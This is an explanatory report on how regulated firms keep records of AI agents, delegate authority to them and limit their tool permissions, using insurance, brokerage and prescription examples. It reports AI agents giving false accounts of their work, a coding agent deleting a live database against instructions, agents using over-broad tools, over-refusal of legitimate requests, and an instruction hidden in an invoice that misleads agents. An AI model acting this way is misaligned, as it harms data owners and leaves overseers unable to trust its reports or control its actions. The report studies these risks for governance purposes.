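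If the only copy of an order instruction is in a model provider's log, that provider is arguably maintaining a broker's record without having filed anything. The broker can avoid this by immediately copying the data to its own storage. But a vendor whose hosted agent writes the order memorandum could still be said to "prepare" it, even if the broker stores it. No SEC guidance appears to address this case.

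SIFMA's *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (2025), a letter to the SEC, reports that some cloud providers already refuse to file these undertakings, so brokers must decide whether to use those providers without fully complying. SIFMA wants the SEC to abolish the requirement. It argues that the SEC has rarely if ever used an undertaking to get records, can compel the broker to produce them anyway, and doesn't impose the requirement on advisers.

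A broker remains responsible for its records when it hires an outside company to store them. In 2023 J.P. Morgan Securities paid a $4 million penalty after its staff permanently deleted about 47 million electronic messages, many of which it was still required to keep. The firm had relied on its storage vendor's assurances that the system would prevent such deletions.

Under HIPAA, a model provider that receives chart text on a hospital's behalf is a business associate, and its contract must require it to make its relevant records available to the Department of Health and Human Services. When the contract ends, the provider must return or destroy the health information if feasible, so a hospital that needs the provider's logs should collect them before it cancels the service. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act is more explicit about recovery and requires financial firms' technology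 contracts to ensure that the firm can get its data back in an easily accessible format if the provider becomes insolvent or stops the service.

### Producing the records

Brokers must promptly furnish legible, true and complete copies of their records on request. If the SEC asks for an electronic record, the broker must supply it, with any history of changes, in a reasonably usable electronic format, which the SEC says means one that common software can read. Brokers must keep communications and most other records in an "easily accessible place" for the first two years. A bank has 120 hours to answer its federal regulator's request for information about its compliance with anti-money-laundering rules.

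Agent data can be hard to produce even when a firm has kept all of it. A tool call from 2026 may contain an internal customer number that can't be matched to a customer once the firm replaces its customer database. If the firm swapped patients' names for reversible tokens, it must keep the table that reverses them as long as it keeps the records. Having staff try to produce one old claim in full each year would expose most of these problems.

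### Whether an agent's own account can be a record

Agents often finish a task by writing a summary, such as "I compared the invoice with the estimate, found no differences and paid $4,200." Once the host saves that sentence to the claim file, the insurer has to keep it, whether or not it is reliable evidence of what the agent did.

The program that makes a payment records it, and the entry exists because the payment happened. The model generates its summary from the text in its context, so it can write that it compared two documents even if it did not. Rule 204-2 requires an adviser's records to be true, accurate and current, so an adviser that keeps an agent's false summary as its only record of a trade violates the rule.

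Experiments show that a model's account of its own work can be wrong. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 model often described running code that it had no tool to run, and defended the claim when users questioned it. The same year, Anthropic researchers tested models' written reasoning by slipping hints into questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the rates may be out of date, but a firm still can't tell from a summary alone whether it is accurate.

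Incidents outside the laboratory had larger consequences. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database that held records of more than 1,200 executives, despite instructions to change nothing. It then told the database's owner, the investor Jason Lemkin, that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. In the same month a user of Google's Gemini command-line tool asked it to move files into a new folder. By his analysis, the command to create the folder failed, the agent carried on as if it had succeeded, and most of the files overwrote one another.

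In early 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks testing agents that had email accounts and control of their own computers, and published the results as *Agents of Chaos*. Several agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. One reported deleting a confidential email when it had only reset its own mail program, and the message was still on the email provider's server. If an agent falsely reported deleting a patient's data in this way, the hospital would have a false written assurance that the data was gone.

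Claim handlers also write inaccurate notes, and the law has long accepted notes they write from memory. But an examiner can question a handler, who may remember the claim and can lose their job for lying. An agent asked a month later why it paid a claim generates new text instead of recalling the decision.

An agent's summary is still useful as a guide to a long transcript, provided the firm labels it as machine-written and keeps the tool results as evidence. The host could also check each summary against the tool calls. If a summary mentions a comparison with the estimate but no call fetched the estimate, the insurer should have a person review the claim before paying it.

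### Penalties for missing messages

The SEC's cases over off-channel messages are the best evidence of how strictly it enforces these rules. SIFMA counts more than 90 cases and $2.2 billion in penalties. Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives a total of over $1.1 billion for the SEC and FINRA since 2022. SIFMA's total is probably closer for the whole campaign, because the SEC alone announced about $1.1 billion in penalties for one group of 16 firms in September 2022.

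Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, two SEC commissioners who objected to the campaign, pointed out that most of the cases revealed no violations beyond the recordkeeping failures. A firm that loses its agents' records therefore can't assume the SEC will overlook the failure because no customer lost money. In September 2024, however, the SEC imposed no penalty on Qatalyst Partners, which had reported its own failures, cooperated and fixed them, so SIFMA's complaint that the SEC ignored good faith is too strong.

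Firms should be careful about applying these cases to agents, because the cases involved employees, often senior ones, who had bypassed their firms' systems. If an agent's host deletes transcripts after 30 days, that is a configuration failure, and regulators may treat it more leniently, though the rule does not distinguish between the two kinds of failure.

### Proposals to change the rules

The SEC's current leadership wants to narrow these duties. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, criticized the agency's earlier enforcement over off-channel communications in a 2026 speech to SIFMA's members, according to Mondaq's *SEC Chairman Atkins Outlines Vision and Priorities* (2026). The SEC's agenda for October 2026 included the proposal on brokers' "business as such" test and another to amend advisers' Rule 204-2, both of which the SEC labels deregulatory, according to Sidley.

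By early December, the SEC appeared to have issued neither. The delay means little, since practitioners generally don't treat the agenda's dates as meaningful, according to Proskauer's *SEC 2026 Agenda Key Takeaways for Investment Advisers and Investment Companies* (2026). FINRA seems to be leaving its general recordkeeping rule, Rule 4511, unchanged. None of the 2026 titles in FINRA's *Notices* mentions a change to it, though FINRA did ask for comments on modernizing its rule on communications with the public.

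SIFMA's letter shows what brokers would like the SEC to propose. They want the duty to keep communications to exclude AI-generated meeting summaries and all inputs to and outputs from AI tools. SIFMA argues that these inputs and outputs are not communications between natural persons. The letter also proposes that advisers keep communications for three years instead of five, and that firms with reasonable policies be protected even if some messages go missing.

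That reasoning works for an employee who asks a model to shorten a paragraph, but it works badly for a chatbot that answers customers. SIFMA's draft rule covers messages between customers and people who must register with the broker, and a chatbot is not a registered person. Read literally, the draft would let a broker delete a chatbot's message to a customer about a bond, even though it covers a representative's email to the same customer about the same bond. FINRA's rule on public communications would still require firms to keep many such messages, but FINRA is now reviewing that rule.

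## What authority a firm can give an agent

Delegated authority is the legal power, within limits, that one party gives another to act in its name. Whether the insurer could lawfully let its AI agent decide to pay $4,200 on claim C-20418 depends on this authority, as does whether the insurer would have to honor an offer above the agent's $5,000 limit. Complete records would show an examiner that the agent made the payment, but the examiner could not answer either question from them.

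### Actual and apparent authority

US judges built the law of agency around people who act for other people. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarizes that law in the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006). Courts often follow the Restatement, though it doesn't bind them. An agency relationship exists when one party, the principal, agrees that another will act on its behalf and under its control, and the other agrees to do so. The party who acts is the legal agent, which is not what software engineers mean by "agent".

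A legal agent has actual authority to do what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. This includes deciding details that the principal left open. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a manager who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. The assistant pays $150 for a courier when others charge $100 and $75. The manager never mentioned price, but the assistant could reasonably believe that the urgency justified it, and so probably had authority to pay it.

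Apparent authority depends on what an outsider reasonably believes. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* gives the example of a bar manager who tells a distributor that she may sign deals for new products. Under the Restatement, her word alone would not be enough, because the distributor's belief must trace back to something the bar's owner did, such as making her the manager.

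Suppose a human claims handler with a $5,000 limit offers a claimant $6,000 in a letter on the insurer's letterhead. The handler has no actual authority to make the offer. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, the insurer probably has to honor it anyway, because it put the handler in that job and the claimant had no way to know about the limit. A claimant who gets the same offer from an AI agent is in the same position, but the doctrine was written for legal agents, and software may not be one.

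### Software as an instrument

A comment to section 1.04 of the Restatement states that a computer program cannot be a principal or a legal agent, and that programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt (2026), a law review article on governing AI agents, calls this the apparent consensus but points out that the words "at present" leave room for change. It also notes that the Restatement cites only one article in support and omits earlier scholarship that disagreed.

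Desai and Riedl argue that software can't be a legal agent because it can't consent to the relationship, as a legal agent must. They add that agency law controls legal agents through the threat of lawsuits, lost pay and punitive damages, none of which deters a program.

Scholars disagree about whether agency law should apply to software. John Fischer argued in 1997 that if a business uses a computer in the way it would use a human agent, the law should treat the two alike. Matthew Scherer notes that agency law already expects legal agents to use discretion and sometimes to act against their instructions, which is also the main worry about AI agents. Anthony Bellia thinks the resulting relationship would be unrecognizable as one of principal and agent, and Shawn Bayern thinks applying the doctrine would complicate the law for no benefit. Samir Chopra and Laurence White think the case for agency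 law grows stronger as software becomes more autonomous.

Simon Chesterman's objection matters most to customers. A principal is not liable for acts outside a legal agent's actual or apparent authority, so the doctrine could fail when an AI agent does something unexpected. If the claims agent is an instrument, the $6,000 offer is the insurer's own mistake, but if it is a legal agent, the insurer can argue that the agent had no authority to make the offer.

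The difference would matter little to most claimants, because apparent authority would still protect them. It would not protect a repair shop whose invoice contained a hidden instruction to raise the payment, since the shop could hardly believe that the insurer had agreed to the higher amount. But the insurer could also resist that payment as fraud if the law treats the agent as an instrument.

If software is an instrument, the authority it uses has to come from a person. A manager who may approve claims up to $2,000 cannot settle larger ones by setting up an AI agent with a $5,000 limit. The insurer needs to know who set the limit and whether that person had the authority to set it.

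### Contracts that no person reviews

A tool can still commit its user to a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. New York has its own statute on electronic signatures and records. UETA uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without a person's review. Despite the name, the drafters' comments describe the program as its user's tool.

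Under the central rule, which Massachusetts enacted in *Automated transactions; contracts*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, and so can an electronic agent and a person. If an insurer's agent and a claimant's agent agree on a $4,200 settlement overnight, neither side can escape it merely because no one was aware of it at the time. The drafters reasoned that the intention to make a contract comes from programming and using the machine.

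UETA leaves the contract's terms and the effect of one side's mistake to ordinary contract law. Courts have little experience with mistakes by software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered cryptocurrency trades that two programs had made at about 250 times the market price. It asked what the programmer knew when he wrote the software, and refused to undo the trades. That approach works badly when a language model sets the price, because no programmer chose it. UETA's drafters assumed that programs would stay within preset instructions, but they foresaw software that could act autonomously and left courts free to interpret the Act accordingly.

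UETA also leaves other law in force. Software can form an insurance contract under the act, but a company still needs a license to sell insurance.

### Rulings on what a firm's software says or does

The best-known ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight after a grandmother's death, that the airline would accept a request for its reduced bereavement fare after the trip. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. According to Desai and Riedl, the airline essentially argued that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives".

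In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) the tribunal rejected this defense, which it thought amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers don't have to check one part of a website against another. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, and because it rests on negligence, the tribunal didn't need to decide whether a chatbot can be a legal agent.

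Disclaimers can help a firm, but how much depends on who relies on the software. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit by the radio host Mark Walters, after ChatGPT produced text falsely accusing him of embezzlement. The judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings about errors, and the journalist who received the text had not believed it. An insurer would find this defense harder to use, because a claimant has good reason to believe information about the claim from the insurer's own system.

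A firm's promises can also limit what it may delegate. Families sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used an algorithm to cut off coverage for nursing care. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let their contract claims proceed because the policy documents said clinical staff and physicians would make such decisions.

In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed the job applicant in *Mobley v. Workday* to pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers. The judge reasoned that employers had delegated the traditional task of rejecting candidates, so Workday could count as their agent under anti-discrimination law. This reasoning treated the company, not its software, as the agent. Like the UnitedHealth decision, this ruling came early in the case and did not settle who was right.

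No US appeals court appears to have decided whether a regulated firm must honor an AI agent's unauthorized promise.

### Quoting a policy inside a chatbot

An act that binds the firm under contract and agency law may still require a license. Every state requires a person or company that sells, solicits or negotiates insurance to hold a producer license. Husch Blackwell's *Insurance Conversations with a Robot* uses Arizona's definitions as an example. Soliciting includes urging someone to apply for a particular kind of insurance from a particular company. Negotiating includes advising a buyer on the benefits or terms of a particular contract, but only if the adviser also sells insurance or obtains it for buyers.

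The law firm asked a general-purpose chatbot which car insurance would suit a driver in Austin, Texas, who works from home and has a 2021 BMW X3. The chatbot first gave average prices and suggested some insurers, much as a personal finance website would. The lawyers then asked it to act as their insurance adviser. It recommended a specific policy from one insurer, estimated the premium at $75 to $110 a month, and offered to help with the quote form. As far as the lawyers knew, the chatbot's owner had no producer license.

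Under Arizona's definitions, the owner has a decent argument that it was not negotiating, because it neither sells insurance nor obtains it for buyers. The second answer looks much more like soliciting. Husch Blackwell doesn't predict how regulators would react.

Insurance companies that work through ChatGPT have mostly kept the sale with a licensed business. Insurify (2026), a comparison site, launched an app on ChatGPT in February 2026 and at first sent buyers to its website. Casualty Actuarial Society's *Stock Shock* reports that the second app, from the Spanish insurer Tuio, didn't let users buy inside the chat either. Tuio's app gives estimates for information only and directs users to the insurer's channels for an official quote, according to Carrier Management (2026). Experian's app, described in ProgramBusiness' *Experian Launches Insurance Marketplace App on ChatGPT*, offers products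 through a licensed agency.

Insurify went further in August 2026 and now gives real-time personal quotes inside the chat in eleven states. Depending on the insurer, the customer completes the purchase on the insurer's website or through Insurify's own agency. A licensed producer or agency must therefore be responsible for the quote and the sale. But if a shopper asks how much coverage to buy and ChatGPT's model answers with a recommendation that Insurify did not write, it is unclear whether Insurify's license covers that advice or whether OpenAI needs a license too.

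### Settling a claim

An adjuster investigates a claim and works out what the insurer should pay. Many states license independent adjusters, who work for insurers as contractors. Texas and Florida also license insurers' own adjusters, but California and New York don't. If the insurer uses its own AI agent to settle the $4,200 claim in California, no individual needs an adjuster license, and the state regulates the insurer's conduct instead.

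The question is harder in Texas, where the legal definition of an adjuster includes anyone who supervises the handling of claims. That seems to cover the manager in charge of the agent. But the law also defines an adjuster as an individual, so one could argue that nobody needs a license when software makes the decision. A cautious firm would have a licensed adjuster supervise the agent and decide the claims it can't.

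The NAIC's model guideline for licensing independent adjusters has a rule for automated systems that settle claims, but only claims for phones and other portable electronics. Such a system collects the information, calculates the payment and resolves the claim. Only a licensed adjuster, a licensed producer or people they supervise may use it, and a licensed adjuster who is an officer of a licensed company must certify that it complies. The guideline requires the system to be "preprogrammed", which fits a payment formula better than a language model. States could still use the same approach for small car claims.

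### Managing general agents as a model

Insurers have long handed large parts of their business to outsiders. A managing general agent is a company that underwrites policies for an insurer and may settle its claims. Some of these companies took on bad business that helped ruin their insurers in the 1980s, and the NAIC responded with a model act that specifies what their contracts must contain. Its terms translate well to an AI agent:

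| Rule for a managing general agent | Equivalent for the car claims agent |
|---|---|
| A written contract that states the limits of its authority | A signed document that lists the claims the agent may settle |
| No payment above a set amount without the insurer's prior approval | A handler approves any settlement over $5,000 |
| The insurer gets the file if coverage is in dispute, the claim may exceed the company's authority, or it stays open more than six months | The same events send the claim to a handler |
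| No appointing another managing general agent beneath it | No sub-agent may settle claims |
| The insurer may end its settlement authority for cause by written notice | A named person can stop the agent's payments |
| The insurer may inspect and copy its records, and must review its operations on site at least twice a year | Access to the vendor's logs, and a check of settled claims twice a year |

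The model act treats the managing general agent's acts as the insurer's own, so the insurer can't excuse those acts to a regulator by pointing to the limits in the contract.

The NAIC has similar rules for third-party administrators, which mostly handle life and health coverage. The insurer remains responsible for the benefits and the procedures for paying claims, and must review a larger administrator's operations at least twice a year, including once on site. An administrator's fee may not depend on how much it saves in settling claims. It would be useful to apply that rule to AI vendors, because a vendor that earns a share of the savings makes more money when its agent underpays claims.

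Unlike an AI agent, a managing general agent must hold a producer license, may have to post a bond, and can be sued if it breaks the contract. The terms of an AI agent's authority therefore have to bind its vendor. If the insurer built the agent itself, the terms are only an internal policy. Written terms also don't stop an unauthorized payment unless the insurer builds them into the software.

AI vendors face lighter rules than managing general agents. The NAIC is developing a registry of companies that supply AI models and data to insurers, but the registry is not meant to be a licensing regime, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's (2026) report on the NAIC's spring meeting. If a vendor's agent settles claims on its own judgment, the vendor begins to resemble an independent adjuster or a managing general agent, but it is unsettled whether the vendor needs the corresponding license.

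### Recommending a security

A broker-dealer registers with the SEC and joins FINRA, and the people who conduct its securities business must also register, usually after passing exams. Software can't register, but the SEC's Regulation Best Interest still requires both the firm and its staff to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend a security. In 2001 the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, said that an automated message can be a recommendation, and that the more closely it fits the individual customer, the more likely it is to be one.

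If a broker's chatbot suggests a particular bond to a retiree, the firm has probably made a recommendation. A registered supervisor has to oversee that business, but it isn't settled whether a registered representative must also approve each suggestion.

Under FINRA Rule 3260, a broker may not choose trades in a customer's account until the customer has given written authority to "a stated individual or individuals", and an AI agent is not an individual. The customer could name a representative who uses the agent, but if the agent chooses the trades and the representative only glances at them, the representative exercises little of that discretion. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post by FINRA executive Ruppert, lists agents that devise strategies and execute trades among six types that FINRA's members are exploring. The post creates no new requirements.

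To regulate decisions made by software, FINRA has since 2017 required a broker's employees to register as securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing or significantly changing a stock-trading algorithm. The rule covers trading strategies, so it probably doesn't apply to an engineer who writes instructions for a chatbot that recommends bonds.

Investment advisers have more freedom than brokers. Robo-advisers, which choose investments with software, have operated under their firms' registrations for more than a decade, and a client can give written authority over an account to the advisory firm itself. A language model that advises clients would fit these rules more easily than the brokers' rules, provided the firm can show that the advice serves each client's interest.

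### Renewing a prescription

Healthcare has the strictest limits because the law reserves many acts for licensed individuals. The hospital's agent can summarize charts and draft referral letters for a clinician to check, but it can't order a drug on its own authority. Hospitals may let staff begin certain treatments under protocols that the medical staff has approved, but Medicare's rules require a practitioner to sign the order afterward. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* notes that most states' pharmacy and medical practice laws assume a human prescriber, and that some states have passed laws to keep licenses limited to humans.

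Utah is testing an exception in a pilot with the company Doctronic. The software may renew prescriptions, except those for controlled substances, but may not start a new drug or change a dose. The patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or label, and answers questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription network, and then either renews it for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a clinician.

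Utah promised not to enforce some of its rules, but it did not license the software. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, the state's licensing division won't treat the prescription renewals as unlicensed practice. The promise also protects a clinician whose only role is to be the named prescriber and who never deals with the patient.

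In the first phase, a licensed practitioner must authorize every renewal. In the second, the software may send renewals straight to the pharmacist. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that every refill still goes out under a licensed physician's name and that the licensing standards for clinicians are unchanged. But the agreement suspends enforcement of the rules on unprofessional conduct against that physician. In the second phase, a prescription may therefore carry the name of someone who never saw the request and whom the state has agreed not to discipline for it. Patients can still sue, and the company must insure itself against malpractice claims or set aside its own funds.

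The agreement also exempted the software from the telehealth rule that requires a provider to keep medical records and make them available to the patient. State of Utah slides on the pilot's early results list improved record requirements and clearer liability terms among later changes.

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter in April 2026 that objected to the pilot and asked for its immediate suspension. They complained that the state had not consulted the board and warned that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years without an assessment (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state replied the next day. As of spring 2026, it had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But the pilot was still in its first phase, in which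 a clinician checks every renewal, so that record covers only renewals made with this check.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since made it harder to reach the second phase. Doctronic must now fill 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can advance, instead of 250 in total. In a pilot with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, the office requires physicians to agree with the software in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Another company, Nolla Health, may diagnose and treat mild acne, which goes well beyond renewing a drug that a physician chose. By October 2026, two of the state's largest health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had joined the program (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

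Utah can't waive the federal law that requires a licensed practitioner's prescription for these drugs. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signaled it won't intervene. A later administration could reverse that position.

It is also unclear who pays if a renewal harms a patient. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Stanford law professor Michelle Mello says courts haven't worked this out, mostly because nobody has asked them to. She considers most of the 190 medicines in the Doctronic pilot low risk, and worries more that states will approve a narrow use and soon find they have accepted a much wider one.

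## How tool permissions compare with legal limits on authority

Permission is what a computer system lets a caller do, and it can be wider than the caller's authority. In 2023 a hospital in Yakima, Washington, paid $240,000 to settle a federal investigation into 23 security guards who had used their own logins to read the records of 419 patients. The record system allowed this, although the guards' jobs did not entitle them to read those records.

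The car claims agent could overstep in the same way. A manager has authorized it to settle claims of up to $5,000. If the claims system accepts payments of up to $50,000 from the agent's login, a $6,000 payment goes through without an error message, and nothing in the system shows that it was unauthorized. A mismatch is easier to notice when the software refuses a payment the agent was entitled to make.

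In some areas of law, technical permissions determine whether access was authorized. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had looked up a license plate in a database for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access under the federal computer crime law because his login covered the database, even though his department prohibited such searches. Under the rules for regulated firms, however, the answer mostly depends on whether the job required the access.

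### Limits on access in the rules

HIPAA's minimum necessary standard, 45 CFR 164.502(b), requires a hospital to make reasonable efforts to use, disclose or request only the health information needed for a given purpose. The hospital must identify who in its workforce needs access, to which categories of information and under what conditions (45 CFR 164.514(d)). It may let people in some roles read entire charts if its policies justify that.

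The standard exempts disclosures to another provider for treatment, so it doesn't limit what a hospital can include in a referral letter to a specialist. It does limit the hospital's internal uses. The agent that suggests billing codes needs the notes from the visit it is coding, not the patient's psychiatric history from 2009. The agent that prepares summaries needs the charts of tomorrow's patients. Clinicians may have access to every chart because any patient could arrive in an emergency, and an agent that uses a clinician's login gets the same access.

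In finance the equivalent principle is least privilege, giving each user only the access the job needs. New York's section 500.7 applies it to licensed insurers and banks, and also requires them to use privileged accounts only for work that needs them. Under 2021 federal guidance on access to banks' systems, a bank's users include service accounts and applications. A bank can therefore limit an AI agent's access without first deciding whether the agent is legally a user in the same way as a person.

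Segregation of duties means that no one person controls every step of a transaction. Under federal security standards, banks should consider it for staff with access to customer information. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 goes further and requires financial firms to avoid combinations of access rights that would let someone get around controls.

Such combinations are easy to create with agents. Suppose the insurer's agent connects to one server that manages the list of repair shops, another that approves invoices and a third that pays claims. Each server grants a narrow permission, but together they let the agent add a shop, approve its invoice and pay it, and no server can monitor all three steps. Splitting the work between two agents helps only if they have separate credentials. Even then, if both run on the same model and read the same invoice, one instruction hidden in it might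 mislead both.

### What MCP's authorization checks

Authorization is optional in MCP and doesn't cover servers on the user's own machine, so some servers give every caller all the access that the server's stored credentials allow.

A remote server that uses authorization decides which scopes exist and what they mean. If a client calls without a token, the server refuses and can name the scopes the call needs, which Model Context Protocol tells clients to request. If the server names none, the client requests every scope the server advertises. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* defends this fallback because general-purpose clients can't judge which scopes they need, so the user and the authorization server should trim the list. It also warns server developers against advertising every possible scope. If an insurer's developers ignore that warning and name no scopes in the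 refusal, a client that only needs to read a claim will also request permission to pay it.

A client must name the intended server when it requests a token. The token works only for that server, and servers may not pass tokens along, so a token stolen from a calendar server can't be used to access the claims server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* notes that this protection depends on the authorization server supporting the restriction, so an insurer with an old login system should check whether it does.

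The July 2026 version also clarified what happens when an agent needs more permission partway through a task, which MCP calls step-up authorization. Suppose a handler's client starts the day with `claims:read`. At 10:00 the agent tries to settle a claim, and the server refuses and names `claims:write` as the scope it needs. The client should then request a new token with both scopes, so that it keeps `claims:read`. At 2:00 the agent has to add a repair shop as a payee, and the client obtains a token for `claims:read`, `claims:write` and `payees:write`.

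Tabata presents this as support for long tasks that need more privileges as new information arrives, and it does spare users repeated approval screens. But the flow has no step for giving a permission back, so by mid-afternoon the token holds the combination that segregation of duties is meant to prevent. The authorization server can refuse to issue such a token, and it is the natural place for this rule because it receives all the requested scopes together, at least for that server.

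A client that acts for a user should attempt the step-up, while a client that acts on its own behalf may either attempt it or stop. Stopping is safer for an agent that starts at 4 a.m. with nobody present.

### Why a scope can't carry the claims limit

Suppose the manager authorizes the agent to settle claims of up to $5,000 that are assigned to a particular handler, until Friday. The agent's token has the scope `claims:write`. When the agent requests a $4,200 payment, the server confirms that the token has this scope and allows the request. If the server checks nothing else, it will also allow a $42,000 payment, or a payment on a claim assigned to a handler in another office.

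*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the fact that a scope specifies the kind of action, such as a transfer, but not its inputs, such as $100 to Bob. In the paper's tests, every call that kept the action but changed the amount or the recipient passed a scope-based check.

An insurer could define a narrower scope, such as `claims:settle_up_to_5000`. It would need 72 scopes to cover every combination of four payment limits, six kinds of claim and three regions. These scopes would not show which claims are assigned to which handler, because assignments change during the day.

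MCP lets a server choose the required scope after looking at the inputs. The claims server could require `claims:settle_large` for any settlement above $5,000, which works well for a single threshold, but the server's code would still compare the amounts, and the scope would only record who may exceed the limit. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which scopes capture approval for fixed actions and the server that holds the resource makes the actual decision.

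The Friday deadline is the easiest limit to enforce, because tokens expire. But MCP recommends short-lived tokens, and a client can often renew them without a person's approval. To end the authority on Friday, the authorization server must refuse renewals after the deadline and issue no token that outlasts it.

### Relying on the model to respect the limit

The easiest alternative is to write the limit into the system prompt. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated business systems with ten kinds of policy, including limits on amounts, time windows, access to a user's own records, and approval by two people. An attacker model wrote requests meant to cause violations. Every violation used a tool that the policy allowed, as a $6,000 settlement over the agent's limit would.

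Without a policy in its prompt, the agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 5, carried out a forbidden call in more than 98% of these cases. Adding the policy lowered the rate to between 13% and 15%, but the agent also refused about 9% of legitimate requests. The violation rate should be much lower in an insurer's daily use because ordinary claimants aren't attackers, although a dishonest repair shop can try as often as it likes.

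Agents also use broader tools than they need when nobody is attacking them. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave eleven models 544 tasks, each with three narrow tools and three powerful ones, any of which could do the job. They made the narrow tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error, and counted how often a model used a powerful tool while an untried narrow one remained. In healthcare tasks, the rate ranged from 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.6% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

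Failures made agents more likely to choose powerful tools. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in only 5 cases, but turned to one in 35 cases after trying two narrow tools. An agent that can't open one patient's chart because of a network fault may therefore try a tool that exports the whole database.

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates. Ten models choosing tools for email, online shopping and file tasks went beyond the smallest sufficient set in 44% to 61% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 56%, although it was the most restrained model in the other study. The studies' designs probably explain the difference. Yang and colleagues removed tasks whose wording favored the powerful tools, while Li and colleagues made the broader tools more convenient, with fewer inputs, and counted any unnecessary tool as a failure. Real tools are often more like those in *FORTIS*, since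 a tool that fetches everything is easier to call than one that needs a visit number.

The models in both studies are older than the best ones now available, and newer ones may do better. A firm can avoid depending on that improvement by giving an agent only the tools it needs. MCP supports this because it lets a server show each caller only the tools that the caller's scopes allow.

### Checking each call

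**Detailed authorization requests.** RFC 9396, a 2023 IETF standard, lets a client request structured permissions instead of a short label. The claims limit could look like this:

```
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "claim_settlement",
    "locations": ["https://claims-tools.insurer.example"],
    "actions": ["settle"],
    "max_amount_usd": 5000,
    "assigned_to": "handler-318",
    "valid_until": "2026-12-11T17:00:00-05:00"
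  }
]
```

RFC 9396 defines `type`, `locations` and `actions`. The insurer would define the remaining three fields for its own claims, and the authorization server must reject types it doesn't know. The token can then carry the limit to the claims server, which still has to read the fields and enforce the limit. MCP doesn't list RFC 9396 among the standards it builds on, so an insurer can't expect an ordinary MCP client to request permissions this way.

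Sharma and colleagues object that when each task has its own amounts and recipients, such requests are equivalent to asking the user to confirm every step. They also point out that some amounts don't exist until another system calculates them. Both objections are weaker for a standing limit like the insurer's, where one entry covers a week of claims.

A policy engine is a separate program that compares each call with written rules, usually at a gateway in front of the server. It can look up current facts, such as who is assigned to claim C-20418, if the insurer gives it access. MCP now lets a server mark an input for the client to copy into a web header, as it does with the tool's name, so that the gateway can read it. The client can copy an amount this way if the tool defines it as a whole number or as text, but not if the tool uses the general number type that allows decimals. The server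 still has to confirm that the header matches the message.

The engine controls only the calls that pass through it, so an agent with another route to the claims database can bypass it. It also enforces badly written rules consistently. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which tests such an engine, cautions that the engine's rules are an executable policy but do not prove that the policy is complete.

**Checks in the server.** The claims server can check the amount, the assignment and the date before it pays. This is the most dependable place to enforce the limit because the check applies to every client of that server. The claims system behind it may be a poor place, because it receives only the service account's identity, and that account's limit has to be high enough for the most senior handler who uses it. But the insurer must build the same checks into every server and persuade vendors to add them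 to theirs.

| Part of the limit | Scope | Detailed request | Policy engine | Server check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most $5,000 a payment | No | Yes, if the server enforces it | Yes | Yes |
| Assigned claims only | No | Yes, if the server looks up assignments | Yes, with current assignments | Yes |
| Until Friday | Only through token expiry | Yes, if the server enforces it | Yes | Yes |
| No splitting of a $9,000 claim into two payments | No | No | Only with a running total | Yes, from the payment history |
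| The right amount for the damage | No | No | Only with the estimate | Only with the estimate |

An allowed call can also return a new resource or account before anyone has decided what authority applies to it, which is the problem *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) deals with. For example, if a rule allows payments only to listed repair shops and the agent adds a shop to the list, every later payment to that shop may pass the rule.

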